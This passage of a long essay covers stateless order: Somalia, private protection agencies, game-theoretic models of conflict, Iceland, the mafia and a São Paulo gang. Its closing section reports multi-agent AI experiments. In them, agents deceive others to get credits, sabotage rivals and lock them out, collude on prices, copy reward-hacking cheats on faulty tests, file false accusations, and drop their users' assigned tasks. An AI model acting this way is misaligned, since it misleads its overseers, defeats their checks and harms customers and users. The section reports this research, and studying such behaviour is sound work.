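| Adult literacy | 24% | 19% |
| School enrolment | 13% | 7.5% |
| Income per person | $836 | $600 |

Leeson does not count the fall in income as a decline, because he thinks foreign aid, military spending and false reports by factory managers had inflated the earlier figure. He argues that Somalis gained from the end of a government that had seized land, killed opponents and spent 90 per cent of its regular budget on the army and administration. *Somalia after state collapse* (Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh 2008) likewise finds that the Somali economy improved relative to other African economies, but warns that all such data need "extreme caution".

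One of Leeson's 14 improvements is a fall in the share of babies with a low birth weight, from 16 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The second figure is almost certainly an error, because it is far lower than in any rich country.

Better data would not settle what caused the improvements. Somalis abroad were sending home large sums, and the United Nations had brought in aid during its intervention in the early 1990s. Leeson replies that Barre's government had made it harder to send money home, so some of the remittances may have resulted from its collapse. He adds that the intervention provoked fighting. The national figures also include Somaliland and Puntland, which had some form of government, and he could not separate them for most measures.

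Leeson also compares Somalia with its neighbours. Somalia did better than Kenya and Djibouti on several measures, but Ethiopia made more progress than Somalia on life expectancy, infant mortality and sanitation. Ethiopians also got rid of a brutal dictatorship in 1991, but another government replaced it. This suggests that Somalis may have benefited more from the end of a predatory government than from having no government.

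None of the 18 measures is a killing rate. Leeson does report that war caused about 4 per cent of Somali deaths in the calmer years, which he says is close to homicide's 3.6 per cent share of deaths in Mexico. But similar shares of all deaths can mean very different killing rates. If 17 in every 1,000 Somalis and 5 in every 1,000 Mexicans died each year, there would be 68 war deaths per 100,000 people in Somalia and 18 homicides per 100,000 in Mexico. The Somali figure would also leave out ordinary murders.

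### Three different comparisons

Arguments about statelessness often confuse three comparisons. The first is between a stateless society and a good state. Homicide rates in several Western European countries were below 10 per 100,000 in the twentieth century, and outside wartime few people there died by other kinds of violence. Few stateless societies have had rates of violent death nearly that low. The economist Dani Rodrik made a similar comparison in a debate with Leeson at Cato Unbound (2007), arguing that markets work best where the state reaches furthest and that self-enforcing agreements "do not scale up".

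Leeson mainly compares statelessness with a predatory state, and here his case is much stronger. Barre's police could legally torture and kill, and Somalis had no court that could stop them. States also caused many of the 180 million deaths in the twentieth century's wars and genocides. But even if Somalis were better off without Barre, it does not follow that they would have been worse off under a decent government. Leeson accepts that a properly limited government may be better than none.

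A collapsing state is a separate case. War and famine killed about 300,000 Somalis, perhaps 4 per cent of the population, in the year after Barre fell. Leeson leaves this period out of his comparison. That is reasonable for judging how Somalis lived in 2003, but not for deciding whether to bring down a government, because people may have to live through the collapse first.

### What killing rates leave out

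A low killing rate may mean that people have given in to someone stronger. The Semai of Malaysia are famous for being peaceful, but Glowacki notes that they live among more powerful neighbours whom they seem to fear. The Semang, also of Malaysia, and the Sirionó of Bolivia apparently survived by running away. Murder statistics also don't count shopkeepers who pay the mafia every month. In São Paulo, homicide fell steeply while a prison gang gained control of many poor districts.

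Fear also stops people from travelling and trading, and those losses are much harder to count. Andaman Islanders kept close to their own land because, when parties from different groups met by chance, the larger would attack the smaller. If such people rarely met, few would die, but they would also have little chance to trade or marry outside their group. But stateless people in southern Africa exchanged eggshell beads across more than 3,000 kilometres, beginning about 50,000 years ago.

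## Can rival protectors stay at peace, or does one end up ruling?

Where no state protects people, they may hire or follow a protector, and their safety then depends on how he gets on with other protectors. Rival protectors can go to war, or they can stop competing and rule their customers together. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether a society could avoid both outcomes, mostly by imagining one with no state. The histories of Iceland, Sicily and São Paulo allow a partial check on their arguments.

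### Why rivals might prefer arbitration

Friedman (1995), in *The Machinery of Freedom*, proposes replacing the police with private agencies that compete for customers. He imagines coming home to find his television stolen. His agency, Tannahelp, has a photograph of Joe Bock carrying it out, and tells Joe that six large employees will come to collect it in the morning. Joe replies that his own agency, Dawn Defense, will stop them.

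If Dawn sends eight men to defend Joe, the fight will cost both firms money whoever wins. They may have to pay their employees more for the danger and raise their prices, and a third firm will take their customers. So the two agencies go to a private arbitrator. If he finds Joe guilty, Dawn stands aside; if innocent, Tannahelp compensates both Joe and Dawn. Established agencies would name their arbitrators by contract in advance, so that a murderer could not hold out for a lenient judge after the crime.

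Thieves might set up their own agency, but Friedman expects it to lose. Stolen goods are usually worth less to the thief than to the owner, so victims will pay more for defence than thieves will pay for attack. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an agency that wins battles can take money from people who never agreed to pay it.

Friedman considers collusion a more serious danger. If only two or three agencies served the whole United States, they might well combine into a government. If there were 10,000, customers of any group that tried to do so would hire someone else to protect them. He guesses the number would be closer to 10,000, because he thinks police forces serving a million people are far too big to be efficient. He calls his conclusion "guarded optimism".

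Whether rival protectors stay at peace depends largely on whether customers can leave. Friedman compares his proposed society to a world where everyone lives in a trailer and can drive away overnight from a president who raises taxes for a war. Customers of private agencies could change protectors without even moving. But an Icelandic tenant who left his chieftain might lose his farm, and a Sicilian shopkeeper who stopped paying the mafia might have his windows broken.

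### The ability to cooperate is the ability to collude

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that one protection agency would come to dominate each area without anyone planning it. A car is still useful when other people have better ones, but an agency may be useless against a stronger agency's clients, so customers would leave an agency that kept losing. Evenly matched agencies would agree to obey a common judge, which Nozick also counted as a single system. The dominant agency would then stop outsiders from punishing its clients by methods it considered unreliable, and would owe those outsiders protection in return. Nozick thought a minimal state could arise this way without violating anyone's rights.

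The economist Tyler Cowen also expects a common system, but a less benign one. In *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, he calls protection a network industry, in which a firm needs good relations with its competitors. Shoppers don't mind if their supermarket is in a price war, but nobody wants a protector whose decisions the other protectors ignore. Agencies that can cut off an outlaw firm can therefore also cut off an honest newcomer, or a member that charges too little. Having 10,000 agencies would not prevent a cartel if they all relied on a few courts of final appeal. And if there were too many agencies to form a cartel, Cowen argues, there would also be too many to organise to punish outlaws.

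The economist Bryan Caplan (1993), in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*, replies that the two kinds of punishment differ. An agency protects itself by avoiding violent or dishonest firms, because dealing with them may get its employees killed. But if it refuses to deal with an honest newcomer, it gives up a profitable arrangement for its competitors' benefit. A boycott of violent or dishonest firms can therefore hold without coercion, while a boycott of honest newcomers usually can't. Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, law, and the paradox of cooperation*, develop this into a general distinction between cooperation that is self-enforcing and cooperation that is not.

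Caplan also doubts that protectors would form a strong network. Most crime is local, so the 20 or so agencies he imagines in Los Angeles would seldom deal with agencies in Boston. They could settle disputes in pairs, without a central body that could expel members. And since agencies would also patrol streets and guard buildings, an expelled firm could still stay in business.

Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, accept that collusion needs more organisation than arbitration does, but they think arbitration already needs a great deal. Suppose a client of the agency Able accuses a client of the agency Baker. Each agency can press its side by force or back down. Each would most like the other to back down, but would rather back down itself than fight. There are two peaceful equilibria, one in which Able backs down and one in which Baker does, and neither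 depends on whose client is in the right. An agency that always backs down will lose its customers, so each has a reason to fight early on to establish that the other will back down.

An arbitrator can tell the agencies, based on the evidence, which of them should yield in each dispute. The agencies must first agree on which firms belong to the system, who may judge, what rules apply, and what happens to a member that ignores a ruling. Once they agree, they can refuse to arbitrate with a new firm, which Cowen and Sutter call Young Guns. The newcomer must then fight constantly or keep giving way, and will struggle to keep customers either way.

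Able might prefer to settle quietly with the newcomer, Young Guns. But the other members can threaten to expel Able, and they can stop hiring any arbitrator who hears a newcomer's case. Able may also lose customers to tougher members if they see it give way. Cowen and Sutter compare this with American college sport. Colleges formed a national association in the early 1900s to limit violence in football, and the association later used its power over the colleges to stop them from paying players.

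The threat of expulsion is weaker against a large agency than a small one, because the others lose little by expelling a small agency but risk a fight by expelling a large one. Caplan's reply therefore works best where protectors are of similar size and deal with each other in pairs. It works less well in the society Friedman describes, where he expects many agencies to find it convenient to use the same courts.

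Protectors may not need to agree on prices to form a monopoly. *From Wild West to the Godfather* models mafias as coalitions of local enforcers who once worked separately. The coalition limits how many enforcers there are but lets each set his own fees, so members have little to gain by leaving. It deters newcomers by keeping more men than it needs. Once it has a monopoly, it profits from robbing people who have not bought protection, because the robberies increase demand for it. On this account, agencies could still end up extorting money even if, as Cowen and Sutter concede, they would find it hard to stop each other from cutting prices.

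### Why violence changes the repeated game

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who cheats loses the benefits of later cooperation. A protector who destroys his rival faces no such loss, because nobody is left to retaliate, and he can also take over the rival's income.

Suppose two equal protectors each earn 2 points a round while at peace. If δ, the weight on the future, is 0.9, peace is worth 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20 points, to each. If they fight, the winner earns 4 a round from then on, which is worth 40, and the loser gets nothing. If whoever strikes first has a 70 per cent chance of winning, he can expect 0.7 × 40 = 28 points, so he gains by attacking if the fight itself uses up fewer than 8 of his points.

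If δ is 0.99 instead, peace is worth 200 and an attack 280, so only a cost of more than 80 will deter him. More generally, if the attacker's chance of winning is w and the fight costs him C, he gains by attacking when

(4w − 2)/(1 − δ) > C.

A protector who wins a war pays for it once but collects the loser's income forever, so the more he cares about the future, the more a war is worth to him. This reverses the usual result for repeated games, in which patience helps sustain cooperation. If striking first gave no advantage, the attacker's chance of winning, w, would be a half, and neither side would gain by attacking, however patient it was.

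Fear can start a war that neither side wants, as Hobbes argued in his account of anticipation. Suppose δ is 0.9 and a fight reduces each side's payoff by 10. Striking first is then worth 18 and peace is worth 20, so neither protector would attack a rival he trusted. But a protector who waits and is attacked has only a 30 per cent chance of winning, which leaves him with an expected payoff of 12 − 10 = 2. If he thinks the chance of an attack is greater than one in nine, he does better to strike first.

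Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, model conflict over time and find that people can waste more when they care more about the future. People also waste more when they start with more resources, when those resources could grow faster, and when fighting is more effective.

Peace between armed rivals has a running cost that my example leaves out, since each must keep paying for weapons and guards.

 

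McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, show that the expense of arming can make war worthwhile even between equals with no first-strike advantage, because the winner no longer has to arm. They tested this on 72 students in Los Angeles. In each round, two players competed for 100 points and each spent 30 on arms, so an even split left each with 20. The players chose once, at the start, whether to split the points or fight, knowing how likely each further round was. If either chose to fight, a random draw decided the winner and the fight destroyed 30 of the 100 points. In any later rounds, the winner collected all 100 without spending anything on arms, and the loser got nothing.

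| Chance of another round | Expected points if both split | Expected points from fighting | Choices to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 55 | 63% |
| 3/4 | 80 | 155 | 66% |

The students fought much more often when the game was likely to continue. They still chose to split about a third of the time when they could expect nearly twice as much from fighting, perhaps because some players disliked the risk. The experiment's rules also eliminated the loser for good after one fight. In real wars the loser often survives and can retaliate, which restores some of the ordinary reasons to cooperate.

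### When a balance of power lasts

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer modeled when several armed groups can coexist. In his model, each group divides its effort between producing things and fighting over them. The balance lasts only if fighting is not too decisive and every group's income stays above what it needs to survive.

Decisiveness measures how much an advantage in strength matters. In a standard formula, two groups with fighting strengths F₁ and F₂ divide what they are fighting over in the ratio F₁ᵐ to F₂ᵐ, where m is the decisiveness. A group with twice its rival's strength gets 59 per cent if m is 1/2, 67 per cent if m is 1, and 80 per cent if m is 2.

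Suppose both groups always spend the same fraction of their income on fighting, and one starts with twice the other's income. If m, the decisiveness of fighting, is 1/2, the ratio of their incomes falls from 2 to about 1.4 in the next round and 1.2 in the one after, so the groups drift back towards equality. If m is 2, the ratio grows from 2 to 4, then 16, then 256, and the weaker group soon has almost nothing. Walls and long distances tend to make fighting less decisive, while surprise attacks make it more decisive.

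Hirshleifer's second condition is that each group can feed itself. A group that cannot will scatter or submit, even if its rivals could not have destroyed it in battle. When the balance fails, a hierarchy may replace it, or there may be no stable groups. Even a lasting balance may not amount to order, because in this model the groups keep fighting and seizing things from one another.

Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, finds that if groups have trouble getting their members to fight, the balance between them can survive more decisive fighting than Hirshleifer thought. The balance still becomes easier to upset as fighting grows more decisive.

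Changes in relative strength can also lead to war. Suppose that two protectors are evenly matched this year, but that from next year one of them would win nine wars out of ten and could demand 3.6 of the 4 points in every round. If δ is 0.9, the declining side can expect 0.4 a round from next year, which is worth 3.6 today. Even if its rival hands over all 4 points this year, peace is worth only 7.6 to the declining side. Fighting now, at even odds, is worth 20, so it attacks unless the war would do it more than 12.4 points of damage.

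The rising side would gladly promise to go on sharing equally, but next year it would have no reason to keep that promise. The political scientist Tingley studied this problem and likewise found that war becomes more likely when the parties are more likely to keep dealing with each other. Protectors should find it easier to stay at peace if their relative strength changes slowly or if they can see each other's preparations.

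### Is one robber better than several?

If one protector does win, his subjects may be better off than they were under several. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a passing robber takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next one. A settled robber who keeps others out takes only part, so that people have a reason to produce more, and he may pay for roads or irrigation if they increase what he can take. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s, whom many people preferred to the roving bandits he fought.

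Suppose that farmers produce 100 if nobody robs them, and 1 less for every percentage point of the harvest that robbers take. If passing robbers take everything, the farmers produce nothing. A single settled robber does best by taking half. The farmers then produce 50, and he and they each get 25. If two robbers tax the same farmers independently, each does best by taking a third of the harvest. Output falls to 33, and the farmers keep only 11, because neither robber cares how much his demands reduce the other's income.

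Competition between protectors can hurt customers who are not free to refuse. *The political economy of organized crime* (Skaperdas 2001) argues that more competition generally makes people better off in ordinary markets but worse off in protection, because protectors compete by using the force they sell against each other. It cites reports from Russia in the late 1990s that it had become clearer which local boss a business had to pay than in the more chaotic period just after communism. *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas 2006) finds that competing lords can waste everything people save through collective protection. In the paper's model, people do best when they govern and defend themselves, but groups that do so have trouble surviving.

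Olson's argument depends on the ruler feeling secure. A warlord who expects to lose his territory next month has the same reasons as a passing robber to strip it. Even a secure ruler in the example takes half the harvest and causes the farmers to lose half of what they could have produced.

### How Icelanders lost their independence

Because Icelanders could sell or inherit chieftaincies, one man could collect several, and by the early thirteenth century about half a dozen families held nearly all of them. Where one man held every chieftaincy in a region, a farmer who disliked him had no other chieftain nearby to follow. A tithe introduced in the 1090s may have contributed to this concentration. About half of it went to the owners of local churches, who were often chieftains and received the money whether or not their followers were satisfied.

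The remaining lords then fought each other for control of the country. One was Snorri Sturluson, the historian whom Jón Loptsson had fostered as a boy. In 1238 Gizurr Thorvaldsson and an ally defeated and killed Snorri's brother and nephew at Örlygsstaðir, in a battle involving well over a thousand men. Gizurr's men killed Snorri three years later. In 1246 about 100 men died in a single day at Haugsnes, and those deaths alone gave the year a killing rate of about 170 per 100,000 people.

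None of the lords won. Several had become retainers of King Hákon of Norway, hoping for his support, and he used their quarrels to acquire chieftaincies and choose which lords to back. He made Gizurr an earl in 1258. Between 1262 and 1264, Icelanders in one region after another agreed to pay the king tax, and in return he was to keep the peace and let them have their laws.

Friedman's warning about having only a few protectors fits these wars well, but his expectation that competition would keep the number high does not. No Icelandic protector came to dominate the whole country, although Nozick's argument suggests that one would. Hirshleifer's model may help explain the timing. An early chieftain led a small following of farmers who soon had to go home to their animals, so he could seldom destroy a rival. A thirteenth-century lord could raise hundreds of men and take over a whole region after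 one victory.

Still, Iceland's system lasted more than three centuries, longer than many states. An ocean also separated Icelanders from any foreign army, and people in most other places would have faced a king much sooner.

### The Sicilian mafia's commission

In the late 1950s, mafia bosses in the province of Palermo set up a commission to settle disputes between families and to control important killings. According to the mafia informer Tommaso Buscetta, its founders at first barred the heads of families from sitting on it, so that no one would become too powerful. That rule did not last, and the commission failed to prevent a war in 1962 and 1963. It dissolved after a car bomb killed seven policemen and soldiers and the state made mass arrests. Mafiosi revived it in the 1970s.

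Salvatore Riina, from the town of Corleone, then used the commission to take over. His faction got a former head of the commission expelled in 1978, and an ally of Riina's took his place. Riina secretly won over members of other families. In April and May 1981 his men murdered two of Palermo's most powerful bosses, Stefano Bontate and Salvatore Inzerillo, within three weeks. Over the next two years they hunted down the dead men's relatives and supporters. Estimates of the deaths run from about 400 to 1,000, nearly all on the losing side. Riina later had several of his own allies killed as well.

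This is close to what Cowen and Sutter fear, since Riina used an organisation for keeping the peace to isolate his rivals. It also resembles the game with elimination, because his faction struck first, by surprise, and left few rivals able to retaliate. The heroin trade was making Sicilian mafiosi rich at the time, which raised the value of winning.

Riina's victory did not last either, because the losers could turn to the state. Buscetta's testimony helped convict more than 300 defendants in 1987. After Italy's highest court upheld most of the verdicts in 1992, Riina's men murdered the two best-known investigating magistrates, Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino. Police arrested Riina in January 1993. Without a state, his surviving enemies would have had nowhere to take what they knew, and he might have ruled for much longer.

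### The PCC in São Paulo

The Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC) is a Brazilian prison gang that inmates in the state of São Paulo founded in 1993, a year after police killed 111 prisoners at the Carandiru jail. By the mid-2000s it dominated most of the state's prisons and the drug trade in many poor districts of the state capital, where it banned killing without permission. Members hold hearings, often by mobile phone with leaders in prison, at which the accused and the victim's side can speak before the leaders decide on a punishment. Offenders outside prison take the threat of punishment seriously because many of them expect to be imprisoned eventually.

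São Paulo state's homicide rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 in 1999 to about 10 a decade later. The political scientist Graham Denyer Willis, who spent time with homicide detectives there, attributes much of this fall to the PCC gang's control over who may kill. Retaliation is less likely when a gang both punishes the killer and forbids the victim's friends to act on their own.

The timing only partly supports this explanation. The fall began around 2000, before the PCC controlled many of the districts. Brazil also tightened its gun laws in 2003, and in the same years São Paulo reformed its police, imprisoned many more people and had a shrinking share of young men. The economist Ciro Biderman and colleagues compared neighbourhoods before and after the PCC arrived and attributed only a modest reduction in violent crime to its arrival. So the gang probably caused some of the fall in killings,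 but not most of it.

The peace also depended on the PCC's relations with other armed groups. In May 2006 the gang attacked police across the state, police and death squads struck back, and about 500 people died in little more than a week. In 2016 the PCC's long truce with the Comando Vermelho, a gang from Rio de Janeiro, broke down. More than 100 prisoners died in massacres the following January, mostly in the north and north-east of Brazil, where neither gang dominated.

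### Four ways such orders break down

Private orders have ended in several different ways, and a safeguard against one is often useless against another.

| Route | How it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | One protector or a small alliance absorbs its rivals and shuts out newcomers | Iceland's leading families; Riina's faction |
| Spiral of revenge | Each side treats the other's retaliation as a new attack | Albanian feuds after 1991 |
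| Preying on clients | Customers can neither leave nor resist, so the protector takes what he likes | Kiosk owners in Perm |
| Defeat by an outsider | A stronger power conquers the protectors, or gains control by backing some against others | Atlantic pirates; Iceland in 1262–64 |

One route to a single ruler can lead to another. Icelandic lords first took control of the chieftaincies, and their wars then gave the Norwegian king his chance to rule Iceland. Escalating revenge can also make people so desperate for peace that they accept a protector who preys on them.

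Some safeguards against one danger make another worse. Having many small protectors makes a cartel hard to form, but it makes a joint defence against an invader just as hard to organise. An alliance can hold off the invader and settle quarrels before they spread, but its members can also use it to shut out newcomers. Customers' best defence against a bad protector is the freedom to switch, but that freedom also lets everyone move to the strongest one.

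## What do AI agents do when nobody enforces the rules?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools, such as by sending messages or running code. Companies now use many agents at once, and agents with different owners are starting to deal with each other. Researchers have therefore begun putting groups of agents in situations like those people faced in Iceland or on pirate ships, where there are no police to enforce the rules or no judge to settle disputes between rivals. These experiments have a big advantage over history because researchers can restart the same society with a single thing changed.

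### Five towns without police

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five versions of a simulated town, each with ten agents, for 15 days. In four towns a single model controlled all the agents, a different one in each, and the fifth town mixed the four models. All four were cheaper models rather than their developers' best. The agents had jobs, memories and more than 120 tools, including ones for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings. They used up energy over time and died if it ran out. A constitution banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but complaints to the police station had no effect. The agents could still punish offenders if they organised, because they could pass laws with 70 per cent of the vote and could vote to delete a resident.

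| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crime | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Kept rising throughout | Moderate activity and some real disagreement |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | The most votes, many of them against |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | Very little | No votes at all |
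| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10, within four days | Rose quickly until everyone was dead | A few proposals |

Violence probably did not kill the residents of the Grok town, though the town resembles Hobbes's state of war. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) concluded from the town's logs that the agents had run out of energy, some while holding credits that would have bought more. Crime had also gained them nothing of value. The GPT-5-mini agents died out with hardly any violence, while all ten Gemini agents survived two weeks of arson and assault. The crime figures are therefore a better guide than the number of survivors to whether the rules held.

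The Claude town was peaceful, but its agents were not always honest. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against their credit records and confirmed 18 cases, the most of any town, in which an agent begged for credits by saying it had none and would shut down, even though it still had some.

Agents also had trouble keeping promises, as Hobbes would have expected. In the Grok town, they offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, only two traded votes and no completed bribes were confirmed in the records. Deals failed because the promised payment never arrived, the other agent voted the wrong way, or the money was returned.

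In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes. The Grok agents there broke the rules in 0.4 per cent of their actions, compared with 4.6 per cent in their own town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that agents adapt to the norms around them, but this is weak evidence because the figures come from one representative run of each town. Other runs were reportedly similar, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues later built their own version of the town and found that crime varied greatly between runs with identical rules.

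### Three agents with incompatible orders

The residents of these towns had little to fight over. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a test in which agents had more reason to fight. The researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed, and each had enough control of the server to lock the others out. The researchers ran the test 120 times for each model, for four hours at a time.

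Each agent was only following its own instructions, but with every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, protected their own, and sometimes made their actions look like a rival's. This resembles Hobbes's account of people fighting because they distrust each other.

Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with one agent shutting out the others, or did not end at all. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. The agents worked out that their orders conflicted, apologised, cleaned up the sabotage and asked a human to intervene. In some runs, though, one copy locked the others out and made peace only after it had won.

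In several runs the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a tournament, agreeing to test how fast the program ran in each language and keep the fastest version. The losers then gave up the project, although their own users had told them to finish it. Cowen and Sutter thought rival protection agencies would need this kind of rule. The winner had thought about which measures would look neutral while favouring its own language, and had reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". An agreed procedure can end a fight even when one side has skewed it in its own favour, as long as the losers accept the result.

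These truces were between copies of one model, which tend to think alike. This can help them understand each other, but it also leads them to make the same mistakes at the same time. Anthropic found that agents who could talk during a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and cheated at once. In another test, agents sharing a system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117.

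Agents that cooperate well can also cooperate at other people's expense. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched each other's public prices to the penny when they didn't. This cartel left customers paying more, and it was a self-enforcing arrangement because no one enforced it from outside.

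### How cheating spreads

When AI agents learn that another agent has cheated, they sometimes copy it, whereas the Maghribi traders and the people in Kandori's model avoid a cheat or cheat him back. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. An agent cheated if it wrote code designed only to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

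In the main series, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, each agent could see what its teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of agents cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work.

Rejecting cheats had only a limited effect. After Vaid added an AI reviewer that rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 per cent of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated. Agents may have copied cheats because an accepted one looks like permission, a reason they often gave. They may also have copied them because a cheat shows how to pass a test that honest code can't pass, which would explain why some agents copied even rejected cheats.

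Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nobody marked any of it as accepted. A single planted cheat was enough to start the spread. The share of agents cheating grew from 11 per cent to 30 per cent in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. In Kandori's model, the fear of such a spread keeps people honest, but agents in these networks lost nothing when a neighbour cheated, so the spread did not deter them.

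Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by speaking up. When some of them posted warnings that named the faulty test and the rule, only 12 per cent of agents in the networks were cheating after three rounds. In small teams, one cheat led 61 of 80 agents to follow, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after a second. Once the system had accepted the cheat, warnings worked much less well, and 82 per cent of agents still copied it.

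Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than its OpenAI rival, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

Agents sometimes enforce rules without being asked. According to the website tbreak, researchers at Google DeepMind set 100 Gemini agents to work on 71 mathematical problems. One found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and within 27 minutes false solutions had spread to every problem still open. Another group of agents examined the false proofs, warned the others, refused to continue and filed complaints. Many of the human arrangements in this history began with people who did much the same, but the agents protested too late to stop the cheating.

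### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the theory behind self-enforcing order more directly. Six models were told to earn as many points as they could in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the first section. In a single round with no chance of meeting again, all the recent models cheated nearly every time. Only GPT-4o, an older model, often cooperated.

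The researchers then changed the game in four ways. With repetition, the same agents had a 0.8 probability of meeting again after each round. With reputation, each agent met a new partner every round but could see how that partner had recently behaved. The other two changes let the agents bind themselves.

One arrangement was a mediator that plays for any agent that hands over its decision. Such a mediator might cooperate if both agents hand over their decisions and cheat if only one does. Handing over the decision then earns an agent 2 points instead of 1 if its partner does the same, and never earns less than cheating would. The other arrangement was a contract. If it makes a lone cheat transfer 1.5 points to the victim, an agent facing a cooperator gets 2 points by cooperating and only 1.5 by cheating. Facing a cheat, it gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by cheating. It should therefore cooperate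 whatever the other agent does. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

The scores below run from 0, if everyone always cheated, to 1, if everyone always cooperated. The last column shows what happens when users keep switching to the models that earn the most.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After users switch to better models |
|---|---|---|
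| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners too | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediators did best, but the experiment's software enforced both. It made the mediator play exactly as announced and moved the points a contract required, and no agent could refuse the transfer. The software served as the coercive power that Hobbes thought agreements needed. These two results therefore show how useful a perfect enforcer is to AI agents, but not that agents can manage without one.

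Repetition had no such help, so its score of 0.99 is the best evidence in any of these tests for a self-enforcing arrangement among AI agents. But the conditions were favourable. The weight on the future, δ, was 0.8, which means a player in the prisoner's dilemma needs to be only 25 per cent sure that its partner will answer cooperation with cooperation. No agent could eliminate another. The high score also appeared only after most of the models that played badly had dropped out.

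Cooperation fell sharply when partners kept changing, even though agents had information about their partners' pasts. Kandori and Dixit would have expected this fall if agents lacked that information. Agents that could see more did slightly worse. The models seem to have made little use of the longer record, which should in theory help because it shows whether an agent that cheated was punishing a cheat or robbing an honest partner. They cheated 80 to 100 per cent of partners that had just cheated someone, and cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with newcomers.

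Exclusion also did little in a test of smaller models. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had 12 agents play 20 rounds in groups of four. Each received 10 points a round and could put some into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. A point in the pot therefore returned only 0.4 to the agent that gave it. Agents rated each other, and those with poor ratings were less likely to get into good groups and could lose their place altogether. Low contributors got worse ratings but barely raised their contributions in response. Letting the group talk before each round added a correction more than five times as large. Ostracism worked on the Maghribi traders because they feared losing future business, and these agents may not have looked that far ahead.

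### Punishing an agent that wants conflict

Hyland-Wood and colleagues wanted to know whether the violent Grok town would have been safer with enforcement. The original software was not public, so they rebuilt the town from its published rules and logs and ran it 79 times in four studies. Every run had ten agents, all using the same Grok model, and lasted two or three simulated days. A victim or witness could now report a crime, and the software penalised the offender if the report was proven.

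One agent, Anchor, committed about 90% of the crimes. It was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", so it was not a typical resident. In the study that let agents file reports from anywhere, Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties. Offenders typically committed another crime within one simulated hour of being punished. They also attacked agents that had reported them 32 times.

The penalties were too small to show whether punishment deters AI agents. Hyland-Wood and colleagues calculate that an offender gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation, which raised its pay, and lost 210 if a report was proven. Only about a third of crimes led to a report, so the expected loss was about 69 points even if every report was proven, and about 34 when proof depended on witnesses. Both losses were smaller than the gain, so an agent that only maximized its score would also have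 kept offending.

Better proof may have restrained the agents other than Anchor. When a signed record of every action replaced witnesses, the share of reports that were proven rose from 42 to 92 per cent, and crimes by these agents fell from 28 to 11. But agents in the runs with the signed record also received a warning from the software that a reported crime "is always proven", which may have mattered as much as the record. Anchor stopped committing crimes only when the software blocked criminal actions. In eight runs it blocked 124 attempts, and there were no crimes.

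### False accusations

Edwards and Ogilvie suspected that a Maghribi merchant could profit by falsely accusing a rival. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found that AI agents do this without anyone suggesting it. In three simulated businesses, agents advertised products on social media, competed for users as chatbots or fished in a shared lake. Half were ordinary models. The other half either had been told to win at all costs or had learned to behave badly from training on unrelated material, such as harmful medical advice. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and under the simplest scheme the platform removed whoever was reported.

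In advertising and chatbots, the badly trained agents used false reports to get rid of competitors, and law-abiding agents disappeared almost as fast as offenders. In fishing, the same agents mostly told the truth, probably because a neighbour who took too many fish was costing them money. Agents told to win at all costs accused nearly everyone, and the fishery lost most of its agents within three rounds.

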